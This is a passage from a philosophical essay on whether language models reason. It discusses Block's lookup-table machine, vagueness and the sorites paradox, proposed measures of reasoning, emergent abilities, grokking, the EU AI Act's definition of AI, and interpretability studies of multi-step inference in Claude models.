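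We also judge other people largely by their behaviour, and nobody inspects a colleague's brain before crediting her with an argument. Turing pointed out that without relying on behaviour, we could be sure that someone thinks only by being that person. To avoid endless argument, we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Cappelen and Dever likewise say that people are opaque black boxes, and they ask why we should need to look inside a language model when we don't need to look inside each other. A critic who accepts a person's answer as a sign of knowledge, but not the same answer from a model, needs to explain the difference.

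One reason might be that other people have brains like mine. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, gives an example that limits how much this can matter. Suppose we meet Martians, learn their languages, trade with them, write for their journals and enjoy their films. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours. It would be crude chauvinism to conclude from this that the Martians had no intelligence.

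A better reason for caution is that developers train language models on human writing, so a model will produce the usual signs of reasoning whether it reasons or only copies people who did. Cappelen and Dever estimate that people distinguish things with minds from things without them with well over 99% accuracy. Their example is that we rarely mistake a refrigerator for a thinker, but refrigerators don't imitate people. We acquired our good record in a world where almost everything that could hold a conversation was a person, so it is weak evidence that we can judge machines trained on human conversation. Cappelen and Dever reply to a related worry that our judgements don't depend on a familiar body, since we attribute minds to very strange creatures in fiction, but there the author has already decided that the creature has a mind.

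The comparison with people also counts against this view, because we withdraw credit when we learn how someone got a result. Block describes a man named Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones lets one of them open, plays that move against the other, and carries each reply back to the first board. Once we know this, his games are no evidence that he is any good at chess. It matters where the moves came from, even though we can find that out without looking inside his head.

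### Proofs that nobody had written down

A model that passes an exam may have seen the answers during training. Millière and Buckner compare this to a student finding the answer key online, and they note that researchers consider such contamination a serious problem. Models have also won medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is better evidence of reasoning, but contest problems tend to resemble older ones with published solutions.

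A model's training text cannot contain the finished solution to a problem that nobody has solved. In May 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in a single attempt, the problem about distances between points on which Bubeck and Kambhampati disagreed. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought since 1859, followed in November. The OpenAI result is better evidence of what a model can do alone, because Levent Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann proof.

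A proof is also much harder to get by luck than a short answer. Anyone asked whether the Riemann hypothesis is true could guess "yes", but proving it requires a long series of statements, each following from earlier ones. Other people or a computer can check every statement. If performance is enough for reasoning, producing such a proof is about as clear a case of reasoning as there could be.

Kambhampati could still say that a model retrieves and combines known techniques. That may well be true, but mathematicians also build proofs largely from techniques they have learned. Most combinations of known techniques fail, and finding one that works is a large part of solving a hard problem. The proofs are therefore strong evidence against the idea that models only repeat stored solutions, though they don't show how the models found the right combination.

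### A machine with every reply stored

Block's objection concerns what a machine could do in principle. He first gives his opponents the best definition of intelligence he can, using "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason. On this definition, intelligence is the capacity to give a sensible series of replies to any series of remarks. The definition leaves out a human judge because judges can be prejudiced against machines or easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA picked out key words such as "father" and returned stock replies, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Defining intelligence as a capacity also includes intelligent people who are paralysed or who choose to act stupid.

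This definition avoids the usual objections to defining the mind by behaviour. A good actor can pretend to be in pain, so pain can't just be a way of behaving, but it's hard to see how anything could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent.

Block describes a machine that does so. Two people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. In his thought experiment, a huge team lists every one in which the second party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. The machine stores the whole list. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, chooses one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, it finds those that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way until the hour is up.

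The machine has a sensible reply to everything, so it meets the definition. But it only matches strings, and Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

Block's example excludes only one kind of processing and doesn't require any particular kind, so the Martians can still be intelligent. He says that his machine's processing lacks "richness", and admits that he can't say much about what richness is. His objection doesn't require him to, just as we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive even if we had no better definition.

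### How large the table would be

The obvious reply is that nobody could build such a machine. In the height task with seven people, the lookup table has about 152 million entries, which a laptop could store. With 20 people, there are 20! orders of height (20 × 19 × 18 and so on down to 1), 19! orders of the statements and 380 possible questions, so the table needs 20! × 19! × 380 entries, or about 1.1 × 10³⁸. Even if each entry took only one atom of silicon, the table would weigh about five billion tonnes. The chain program can handle 20 people without new code.

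Shrinking the table requires the program to do more of the work itself. If the program first puts the statements in alphabetical order, 211,680 entries are enough for seven people. If it also relabels everyone from tallest to shortest, it needs only 42. But to relabel them it has to work out the order of their heights, which is most of the problem.

The numbers are far larger for conversation. Block roughly guessed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of 100 sentences. McDermott limits the judge to messages of up to 500 characters, made mostly of common words, and still gets about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages for a single turn. For an hour-long conversation, the exponent is over 17,000. By comparison, the observable universe contains only about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, an extremely small unit of volume. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational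 Complexity* (2011) points out that the resources such a table requires grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

*There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) concludes that no machine can pass the Turing Test by memory alone. Its supplement, *Calculating the critical Turing Test length*, explains that the longest test such a machine could pass depends on the size of its store and how densely it packs information. Turing may have had a similar reply in mind. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* reports that Jack Copeland finds an appeal to the practical limits of storage in Turing's 1952 broadcast.

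Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible. A definition of intelligence is meant to state what intelligence is, so a single possible counterexample refutes it. He adds, not very seriously, that if matter were infinitely divisible, creatures the size of electrons could record the conversations for us. His answer is correct for definitions, whatever the size of the table.

Dennett suggested redefining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion in the search for a reply. Block replies that this concedes his point, because it places a condition on the processing. He also thinks the condition is hard to state. If a system must avoid the explosion entirely, people may not qualify, since our methods might also break down on long enough tasks. If it only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some version of Block's machine might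 qualify. The concession is more important than this difficulty, because someone who accepts Dennett's condition no longer thinks that performance is all there is to intelligence.

Block also sketches a machine that imitates you without an enormous table, by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. When you do philosophy, he says, the machine is working out where particles go, not doing philosophy. This would be a direct counterexample to the claim that simulated reasoning is reasoning, though Block says only that the machine is "arguably" unintelligent. The example is much less convincing than the table, because a simulation that detailed would reproduce every stage of your thinking in order, with each stage leading to the next, and the table contains no such stages.

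### Whose reasoning the table contains

The table's replies may come from the reasoning of the people who wrote them. Block accepts this, saying that if his machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He denies that the same is true of every program, since a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could find answers its makers never thought of.

McDermott takes the point further by imagining a crowd of tiny actors who prepare replies to everything the judge might type next, and a machine that plays back the one that fits. The judge is then talking to the actors with a short delay. If the actors prepare replies further ahead, even for the whole conversation, the delay gets longer but the judge is still talking to them. So a table written by people, like a telephone, only relays what people say and is not itself a contestant in Turing's game.

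This is a good reason for not crediting the machine, but it can't be the whole explanation. Block remarks in a note that his machine would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident. There would then be no authors to credit, and the machine would still only match strings.

McDermott also argues that the table might itself be intelligent. If a computer program could model a human mind, another program could automatically convert it into a table covering every possible hour of conversation. The table would be an optimised version of the original, so we should grant it whatever mental states we grant the original. McDermott thinks we dismiss the table too quickly because we look at the simple program that searches it instead of the table as a whole.

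For the height task, we could run the chain program on every possible input for seven people and store the answers in a table. The table wouldn't reason its way to its answers, whether or not we call it intelligent. The chain program combined statements while filling the table, but the finished table combines nothing when someone asks about Bea and Eve. Similarly, someone who once worked out 7 × 8 by reasoning isn't reasoning when she later recalls the result. The same is true of the table as a whole, since someone could change one entry without affecting any other answer. An error in the chain program's procedure would affect many answers, because the program uses the same procedure for all of them.

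### What the objection leaves standing

*The Turing test as interactive proof* (2007) describes two common attitudes to Turing's test. Most philosophers think passing it isn't sufficient for intelligence. Yet if a machine really passed a full version of the test, it would seem mere "orneriness" to deny that it was intelligent. These attitudes conflict only if the test is meant as a definition of intelligence.

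Block's lookup table shows that reasoning can't be defined by performance alone, so inner structure is part of what reasoning is. But nobody could build a table that handled long conversations. Any real machine that performs well on a wide enough range of new problems must therefore do something other than look up complete answers. Its behaviour is good evidence that it has the kind of structure the table lacks.

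Cappelen and Dever accept that something could behave exactly as we do without having a mind. They compare the evidence to finding Jones standing over a corpse, knife in hand. He might be innocent, but that mere possibility doesn't make us less confident that he did it. To use Block's machine as an objection, a sceptic would have to identify what the machine lacks, show that thinking requires it, and show that language models lack it too. This demand is fair, and it means that evidence about how models work could overturn the conclusion that they reason.

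The strength of the evidence depends on the tests. A table of every answer would be too large to store, but much smaller shortcuts exist. The score learner stores seven numbers, yet it gets all 21 pairs right as long as the order of heights stays the same. Block suggests that a small set of stored conversations plus some of ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people in a long conversation. McDermott replies that nobody has come close to building this. The chatbots of the time did well in contests only because the interviews were short and the organisers asked judges not to probe too hard. Success on a narrow set of familiar problems is therefore weak evidence of reasoning, much weaker than success on long, varied and new ones.

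### Why a language model is not a lookup table

Millière and Buckner suggest assuming at first that a language model is a machine like Block's, then looking for evidence against that assumption. The assumption isn't absurd. Neural networks can memorise randomly assigned labels for millions of examples, where there is no rule to learn. Language models have also reproduced long passages of copyrighted text word for word, as lawsuits against OpenAI document.

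But a model has far too little memory to store a reply to every possible input. The largest version of Llama 2, a 2023 model, has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and its developers trained it on 2 trillion tokens. That is about 29 tokens per parameter, so the model can't have kept a full copy even of its training text. A table of replies to everything a user might type would be vastly larger than that text. In the height task with 20 people, the table has about 10²⁶ entries for every parameter in a trillion-parameter model. If such a model reliably solves new 20-person problems, it must be using a method that works for many problems.

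Models also produce text that nobody has written before. Millière and Buckner argue that models can flexibly blend patterns from their training data into something new, and point out that many empiricist philosophers have thought intelligence could arise from this kind of flexible copying. The proofs of 2026 are stronger evidence of novelty than any blend of familiar phrases, because a new valid proof is harder to produce than a new combination of words.

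A model may still store some of its answers, as people do, but its memory is too limited to have stored them all.

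## Why a capacity that comes in degrees is hard to place on a line

A system that stores some answers and works out the rest falls between the lookup table and the chain program. Anyone who thinks the chain program reasons and the table doesn't should also have a view on these mixtures. Forming that view is difficult even when we know exactly how each mixture works.

### Deleting the stored answers

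Seven systems could each do the height task for seven people using a table of stored answers and the chain program. Each system looks for the whole input in its table and runs the program only if the input isn't there. The first system has a full table, so its program never runs. The second has no stored answers comparing the tallest person with the shortest, who are six links apart, so it works those out. The third also works out pairs five links apart, and so on until the last system, whose table is empty. All seven give the same answers, but of the 21 possible pairs, they compute 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and 21 respectively.

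With only six changes, perhaps one of them matters. But we could also delete the stored answers one at a time, starting with the longest chains. The full table has about 152 million entries, so there would be about 152 million changes, each of which lets the program handle one more input. It is hard to believe that any of these deletions turns a system that doesn't reason into one that does. Yet that seems to lead to an absurd conclusion:

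- The system with the full table doesn't reason about heights.
- If a system in the series doesn't reason, neither does the next one, which has one stored answer fewer. (Call this the small-step premise.)
- So the system with the empty table doesn't reason either.

We could equally start from the empty table, assume that it reasons, and add answers until we had to say that the full table reasons too.

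This is a sorites paradox, from the Greek word for "heap". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces it to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding a grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, so it seems to follow that even a million grains don't make a heap. Such a paradox needs a series in which each member hardly differs from the next, and a word that applies at one end but not the other. Boghossian would say that "reasons" applies at neither end of this series. But a similar series could follow a child day by day from birth to the age at which she can take one thing to support another.

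The series concerns whole systems, in which each answer is quite clearly either looked up or worked out. A single answer can also be a mixture of the two. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, points out that people and programs save time by starting from stored intermediate results. For example, a system asked about Ann and Gus might have already stored, for that set of statements, that Ann is taller than Fay, and work out only the last step. If the stored part can be longer or shorter, single answers form a series too.

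### Where the line would be

Epistemicists think that one of the deletions turns a system that reasons into one that doesn't, but that nobody can know which deletion does so. The philosopher Timothy Williamson (2016), who defends this view, says that if you keep removing grains from a heap of sand, at some stage you remove one grain and no longer have a heap, though you can't recognise that stage. If epistemicists are right, the small-step premise is false, ordinary logic needs no revision, and every system in the series either reasons or doesn't.

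On Williamson's account, the way people use a word fixes its boundary, and we can't locate that boundary partly because we can't survey all of that use. A more general reason is that a correct judgement very close to the boundary is right by luck, so it isn't knowledge. Suppose the line falls at the 60-millionth deletion, and someone says that the system just on the reasoning side of it reasons. She is right, but she would have said the same about its neighbour, which doesn't reason.

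Many people find it incredible that our loose use of a word could fix an exact boundary, especially for "reasoning", since speakers don't agree on a criterion and hardly anyone has used the word with half-empty tables in mind. In *What makes it a heap?*, Williamson argues that much of the resistance comes from assuming that the precise truths of science would give us access to all other truths. If he is right to reject this assumption, someone could know every entry in a system's table and every line of its program and still be unable to know whether it reasons.

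Kit Fine thinks the problem arises because a vague word's meaning is incomplete. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), he proposes that a vague sentence is true if it would be true on every acceptable way of making its words completely precise, a view now called supervaluationism. We could make "reasons" precise by requiring a system to compute at least six of the 21 pairs, or at least 15. "The system with the empty table reasons" is true under either requirement. "The system that computes ten pairs reasons" is true under the lower requirement and false under the higher one, so on Fine's view it is neither true nor false.

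Acceptable ways of making a word precise must preserve connections between cases. Fine gives the example that if Herbert counts as bald, so must a man with fewer hairs. Likewise, if the system that computes ten pairs counts as reasoning, so must the one that computes 15. Every precise version of the word puts a cut-off somewhere in the series, so the small-step premise is false on all of them. But the cut-off differs between versions, so no particular deletion is the line. The drawback is that "some deletion makes the difference" is true, even though this isn't true of any particular deletion.

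It is also unclear which precise versions are acceptable, for example whether a system could be required to compute all 21 pairs. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the general problem with twilight, which is the borderline between day and night, though nobody can say exactly when it begins. Sorting the systems into clear reasoners, clear non-reasoners and borderline cases therefore leaves two unclear boundaries instead of one.

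Degree theorists give up the idea that there are only a few categories. The best-known version, fuzzy logic, lets a sentence be true to any degree from 0 to 1. Williamson objects by imagining two heaps that match grain for grain. When "there is a heap on the right" is half true, "there is no heap on the left" is also half true, and the usual rules of fuzzy logic make their conjunction half true as well. But we should reject the conjunction completely, because the heaps are identical. The same would apply to the claim that one copy of a half-empty system reasons while another copy doesn't.

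Dorothy Edgington's theory avoids this result. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, explains that Edgington assigns each sentence a *verity*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how close it is to being clearly true. The verity of "A and B" is the verity of A multiplied by the verity B would have if we decided to count A as clearly true. If we decide that one copy of the half-empty system reasons, "the other copy doesn't" has verity 0. The claim that one copy reasons and the other doesn't therefore gets 0.5 × 0 = 0, as it should.

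Verities also explain why the paradox is misleading. Suppose the verity of "this system doesn't reason" falls evenly from 1 for the full table to 0 for the empty one. Each step in the argument denies that one system doesn't reason while the next one does. Each denial then falls short of clear truth by only about one part in 152 million, so it is easy to accept. But the conclusion of a valid argument can fall short by as much as all its premises combined. Here the shortfalls add up to 1, so the conclusion can be clearly false.

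Keefe objects that this explanation works only if we take the steps separately. The small-step premise is a single general statement, and Edgington's theory gives it a verity of 0, so its being nearly true can't be why it persuades us. We seem to believe it because a single deletion looks too small to matter, not because we have considered the steps one by one, and we accept the individual steps for the same reason. This is a good objection, but it doesn't show that reasoning lacks degrees.

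It makes little difference which of these theories is right when we ask whether a particular model reasons. Epistemicists think there is a line but we can't know where it is, supervaluationists deny that it has one definite location, and degree theorists replace it with a gradual transition. None of the theories provides a number to use as the cutoff, and they all agree about the cases at either end of the series.

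### When two systems have no order

The series is artificially simple because its systems differ in only one respect. Real systems differ in several, and these can vary independently. A system may handle many subjects or few, make mistakes often or rarely, follow long chains or only short ones, and be more or less easily misled by what a problem is about. Here are invented scores out of ten for three systems:

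| System | Range of subjects | Reliability | Number of steps | Independence from content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 9 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Weaker generalist | 6 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Specialist | 2 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

The generalist beats the weaker generalist on every score, so it is the better reasoner. But it beats the specialist only on range of subjects. The specialist wins by 28 to 23 if we add up the scores, but the generalist wins by 41 to 32 if we count range three times. The idea of reasoning doesn't determine how much each score should count, so there may be no fact about which of them reasons better.

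Colours pose the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two reddish patches that differ in hue, brightness or saturation, and we may be unable to say that either is redder. A theory that gives every sentence a single number has trouble with such cases, because any two numbers are either equal or ordered. Fine's approach handles them better. We can treat each reasonable weighting of the scores as one way of making "better reasoner" precise. It is then true that the generalist reasons better than the weaker generalist, but neither true nor false that it reasons better than the specialist.

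A single line can't sort systems that have no single ranking. We could instead set a minimum for each of the four qualities and require a system to reach all of them, but each minimum would have its own sorites series. A minimum of three for range would also exclude the specialist, even though it might be a program that carries out long geometry proofs without a mistake.

### Measures and cut-offs

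Researchers can measure some of these qualities exactly. Højer proposes two measures of how closely a model respects logic. To measure stability, we change a text in ways that shouldn't affect the answer and record how much the model's probabilities move. Suppose a model asked "Bea or Eve?" gives "Bea" a probability of 0.90 and "Eve" 0.10. When the six statements are reordered, it gives them 0.84 and 0.16, so a probability of 0.06 has moved from "Bea" to "Eve". The model's score, written ε, is the largest such movement across all the changes, so a perfectly stable model scores 0.

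His measure of rule-following uses a rule such as modus ponens. We give the model premises to which the rule applies and see how much probability it assigns to the right conclusion. If the lowest probability it ever assigns is 0.97, its score, δ, is 0.03. A perfect score is again 0. Both measures depend on a model's worst case, so two models can have the same score even if one makes its worst mistake much more often.

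A model that always answers "Bea" is perfectly stable when we reorder the statements, but it follows no rule about height. Another model may usually draw the right conclusion but sometimes change its answer when the wording changes. Højer's two measures can therefore rank the same two models differently. They also don't distinguish the full lookup table from the chain program, since both score 0 on both measures for seven people.

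Højer doesn't say how low ε and δ must be for a model to count as reasoning, which is consistent with his view that no score would be low enough. Zero would be the least arbitrary cut-off, but it would exclude nearly everyone, because belief bias keeps people from scoring zero too. Any higher cut-off raises the question of why it shouldn't be slightly higher or lower.

Choi's measure, *intelligence density*, looks at how a system is built as well as what it does:

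I = log₂ N / C

Here C is the length in bits of a full description of the system, including its program and stored data, and N is the number of independent outputs it can produce. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't make it possible to describe the other more briefly. A system has a high density if it has a short description and can produce many independent outputs.

Choi compares ways of multiplying. A table of single-digit products has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01. A table for all pairs from 100 numbers has 10,000 entries. At the same 7 bits each, its density is about 0.0002 (Choi gives 0.00005, but that doesn't fit the formula). The bigger table covers more products, but its density is lower because the length of its description grows much faster than the logarithm of the number of outputs.

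The method taught at school needs only the small table and about 100 bits of rules for carrying, about 800 bits in total, and can multiply numbers of any length. Two n-digit numbers give about 10²ⁿ possible problems, so the method's density is about 6.6n / 800. That is 0.017 for two-digit numbers, 0.83 for 100 digits and 8.3 for 1,000. This density rises without limit as the numbers get longer, whereas the density of a table falls towards zero as the table grows.

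Density measured at any one size only ranks systems, and the ranking can be odd. Choi assigns a single logic gate a density of 0.25, since it has two possible outputs and takes about 4 bits to describe. The gate therefore ranks above the school method until the numbers have 31 digits, even though it is not better at arithmetic.

Choi therefore draws the line at whether a system's density grows without limit as the problems get larger. If it does, the system "knows" the subject, and Choi says that this is not a matter of degree. The school method passes, but a family of adding circuits doesn't, because adding longer numbers takes a bigger circuit. On Choi's account, language models and human brains both pass because neither needs a longer description to handle more text.

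This distinction is real, but it doesn't tell us where to draw the line in the height series. If we allow larger crowds, every system in the series passes, even the one with the full table, because it falls back on the chain program when an eighth person appears. No system passes if we allow only seven people, because the problems can't grow. Choi also treats correctness as a separate matter, so a system could pass while giving wrong answers. And since no real system can take problems of unlimited size, Choi accepts that in practice we have to test with a "sufficiently large" n, which is as vague a term as "heap".

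### Smooth improvement that looks like a threshold

Test scores sometimes seem to show a line, because a model fails a task completely until a slightly better model succeeds. But a steady improvement can produce the same pattern. We can see this by repeating Wu's calculation for long deductions, in which a single mistake ruins the answer, with different chances of getting each step right:

| Chance that each step is right | All 10 steps right | All 100 steps right |
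|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

In each row, the model makes a tenth as many mistakes per step as in the row above. On the 100-step task, this takes it from almost certain failure to a 37% chance of success and then to 90%. On the 10-step task, the biggest rise comes earlier, so the apparent threshold depends on the length of the task as much as on the model.

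This possibility was central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". Peck (2021), in *Scale, abstraction, and connectionist models*, had already argued that higher levels of abstraction are likely to emerge once a network has enough connections. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. For example, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, and scores rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters. However, Wei and colleagues warned that strict scoring could hide gradual progress.

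In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that strict scoring explained many of the jumps. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for getting some digits of a sum right, the scores rose smoothly with model size. They also found that over 92% of the claimed cases in a large collection of tests involved two scoring methods, both of which give no credit for a near miss.

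Scoring didn't explain every jump in performance. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by their size. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain point, and then they began to improve. This happened even when the scoring gave partial credit, so some jumps may reflect a change in what models can do.

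A jump in scores doesn't show that a model has begun to reason. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will usually pass a 10-step test and usually fail a 100-step one. It would be odd to say that it reasons on the first test but not on the second.

### A jump in the method itself

A sudden change in *how* a system gets its answers would be a better candidate for a natural line. Suppose we add a chain program to a bare lookup table. The system gains a general method all at once, since half a program would probably do nothing. If trained networks changed in this way, "reasons" might have a natural boundary, as "ice" does because water freezes at a definite temperature.

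Grokking looks like such a change. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI reported that small networks could quickly learn all their training examples, show almost no ability to handle new ones for a long time, and then suddenly get the new ones right. The network seems to have switched from memorized answers to a general rule.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out what was happening in one of these networks. They trained a small transformer on addition that wraps around at 113, as hours do at 12 on a clock. The network first memorised its training examples. It eventually learned to represent each number as a rotation around a circle and to add two numbers by combining their rotations.

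In the main training run, the network memorised its examples within about 1,400 passes through them. It then built up the rotation method gradually until about pass 9,400, while still doing badly on new examples. Accuracy on new examples rose sharply only afterwards, as training removed the remaining memorised answers. For thousands of passes, the network contained both a partly built general method and memorised answers, so it was a mixture of the kind in the height series.

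Varma and colleagues (2023) later found mixed outcomes too. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, they argued that training favours whichever method gets the answers with smaller weights. Memorising needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, while a general method needs about the same. Near the number of examples where both methods need weights of equal size, they found networks that generalised only partly. When they continued training networks that had already grokked on far fewer examples, the networks again did badly on new ones.

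A general method may also cover less than it seems to. Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained transformers to join facts together and to compare the attributes of things. After grokking, the networks could do both with new combinations of facts they had already used in these tasks. With facts they had learned but never used in the tasks, they could still compare attributes but couldn't join facts together.

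Even a sharp change in method would give us a line only if we had already decided that this change was the one that mattered. Nwadike and colleagues classify grokking as comprehension, not reasoning, because in their view a network can generalise late in training without searching. They also cite work in which training settings determined whether a network generalised quickly, late or hardly at all. Someone who thinks reasoning is applying the same procedure to any content might draw the line at the rotation method. Boghossian wouldn't, because nothing about rotations suggests that the network takes its premises to support anything.

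A network trained on one task might have one important change of method, but a language model learns thousands of tasks. If it learns general methods for them at different times, the model as a whole will improve gradually even if it learns each one suddenly. A natural line for adding on a clock would then not help us decide when the whole model started to reason.

### Lines drawn for a purpose

We often draw sharp lines through vague words because we need to make decisions. Using "child" to mean anyone under eighteen departs from ordinary usage, but as an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone who does this for a special purpose doesn't have to defend the exact cut-off. Eighteen may be a sensible age for a law about contracts even if childhood doesn't really end at that age.

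A railway that wants software to plan connections might draw a similar line for reasoning, requiring the software to solve 99% of new problems with up to 20 steps. A teacher choosing a program to explain proofs might care more about whether its written steps are valid than about how many problems it solves. Both lines could be good even if they sorted the same systems differently.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) draws a line that sounds closer to the question of what counts as reasoning. It requires, among other things, that an AI system be a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The Act's preamble distinguishes AI from simpler traditional software and excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

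The European Commission published guidelines on this definition in February 2025. They exclude basic data processing, such as sorting a database, and simple predictions, such as forecasting a price from its past average. They also exclude some established methods of mathematical optimisation, and programs based on classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by fixed rules. The Commission accepts that some excluded systems can infer "in a narrow manner", but says they have too little ability to analyse patterns and adjust their output on their own. It also says that a complete list of what falls inside or outside the definition is impossible, so the legal line has borderline cases too.

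"Infers" in the Act is closer to the machine-learning sense than to drawing a conclusion from premises. The excluded chess program fits the search definition of reasoning very well, since both its next step and its stopping point can depend on the position. In the height task, the chain program looks like excluded software because a programmer wrote all its rules. The score learner has a better claim to be AI because it learned its scores from examples, although it never combines two statements. However, the guidelines include some hand-built systems, such as expert systems that draw conclusions from knowledge people have encoded.

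The Act's definition is still reasonable for regulation, because legislators wanted to cover systems whose behaviour nobody has fully specified, and learning from data is a reasonable sign of that. But meeting the legal test doesn't show that a product reasons, and a program that fails the test might still reason by one of the philosophical criteria.

### Clear cases stay clear

The word "reasoning" can be useful, and some systems can fail to reason at all, even if nobody can say where reasoning begins. If an unclear boundary ruled this out, there would also be no heaps and no tall people. Williamson points out that we often know whether there is a heap, even though we sometimes can't tell. Likewise, someone who accepts the rule-governed view can be sure that the system with the empty table reasons about heights and the one with the full table doesn't, without knowing what to say about a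 system halfway between them.

Vagueness also doesn't explain the whole debate. Boghossian and a defender of the rule-governed view disagree about whether the chain program reasons, but both are sure of their answer, and neither thinks it is a borderline case. They disagree because they use different criteria, so agreeing on a threshold wouldn't narrow their disagreement.

A borderline case is also different from one that nobody has examined. Until someone finds out how the trained transformer in the height task works, we can't say whether it is a clear case or a borderline one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that wrongly calling a question indeterminate can make people stop looking for an answer they could have found.

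## What researchers have found inside networks

To learn how the trained transformer in the height task works, researchers would have to look inside it. In one way this is easier than studying a brain, because they can record every number the network computes, change any of them and run the same question again. But nobody knows in advance what the numbers represent.

### Probes, interventions and circuits

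A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. We could record the height transformer's activity just after it reads the six statements, and train a probe to predict who comes directly below Bea. If the probe is also right about new problems, the activity contains this information. But as Millière and Buckner point out, that is only a correlation, so the transformer might get its answers without using the information.

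The logit lens is a similar tool that needs no training. A language model turns the activity in its last layer into a prediction, and researchers can apply the same step to an earlier layer. The result is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. Like a probe, the lens shows what information is present in a layer but not whether the model uses it.

To find out what information a network uses, researchers change its activity and see whether its output changes as they predicted. Millière and Buckner describe a case in which researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activity, and the model got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. In a common version called patching, researchers run a network on two inputs that differ in one detail and copy the activity at one place from the first run into the second. If the second run's output changes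 to fit the first input, that place carried the detail.

With enough interventions, researchers can look for a circuit, the part of a network that causes its behaviour on a given task. The circuit is necessary for the task if performance falls when they disable it, and sufficient if performance holds when they disable everything else.

### From Texas to California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released for general use in October 2024. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answers "Austin". This is a two-hop question, because it needs two facts joined. The model might have gone from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might just have learned to associate "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin". The researchers tested this in four stages:

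1. Single neurons in a language model typically do several unrelated jobs. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the model using 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept. They labelled the features by looking at texts that activated them.
2. They traced how the features influenced one another as the model answered. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin".
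3. Since this trace came from the imitation, they checked it in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals.
4. They asked the same question about Oakland and noted which features represented California. Then they went back to the question about Dallas, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento".

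If the model had relied only on an association between Dallas and Austin, changing the state in the middle would not have changed its answer. An association may still have helped, and the researchers found a shortcut operating alongside the two steps. They also say that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are cases where it worked.

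One success doesn't show how often models answer this way. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), another Anthropic study, tested 50 two-hop prompts on three Claude 4.5 models. The researchers identified concepts with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, it finds the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later, on average across a thousand texts. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens detected "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers swapped the "spider" pattern for the "ant" pattern, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

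Across the 50 prompts, the researchers chose each replacement concept at random from the same category. The swap produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, so the model was using the concept before it had the answer. This counts against the possibility that the pattern for "spider" already contains some "8" and that the swap just exchanges one answer for another.

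The failed swaps are harder to interpret. The model may have taken a shortcut on those prompts, or the swap may have missed part of the model's representation of the concept. Shortcuts were common in earlier models. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, describes a study in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three once researchers removed the questions that models could answer by direct association.

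### A network that learned to follow chains

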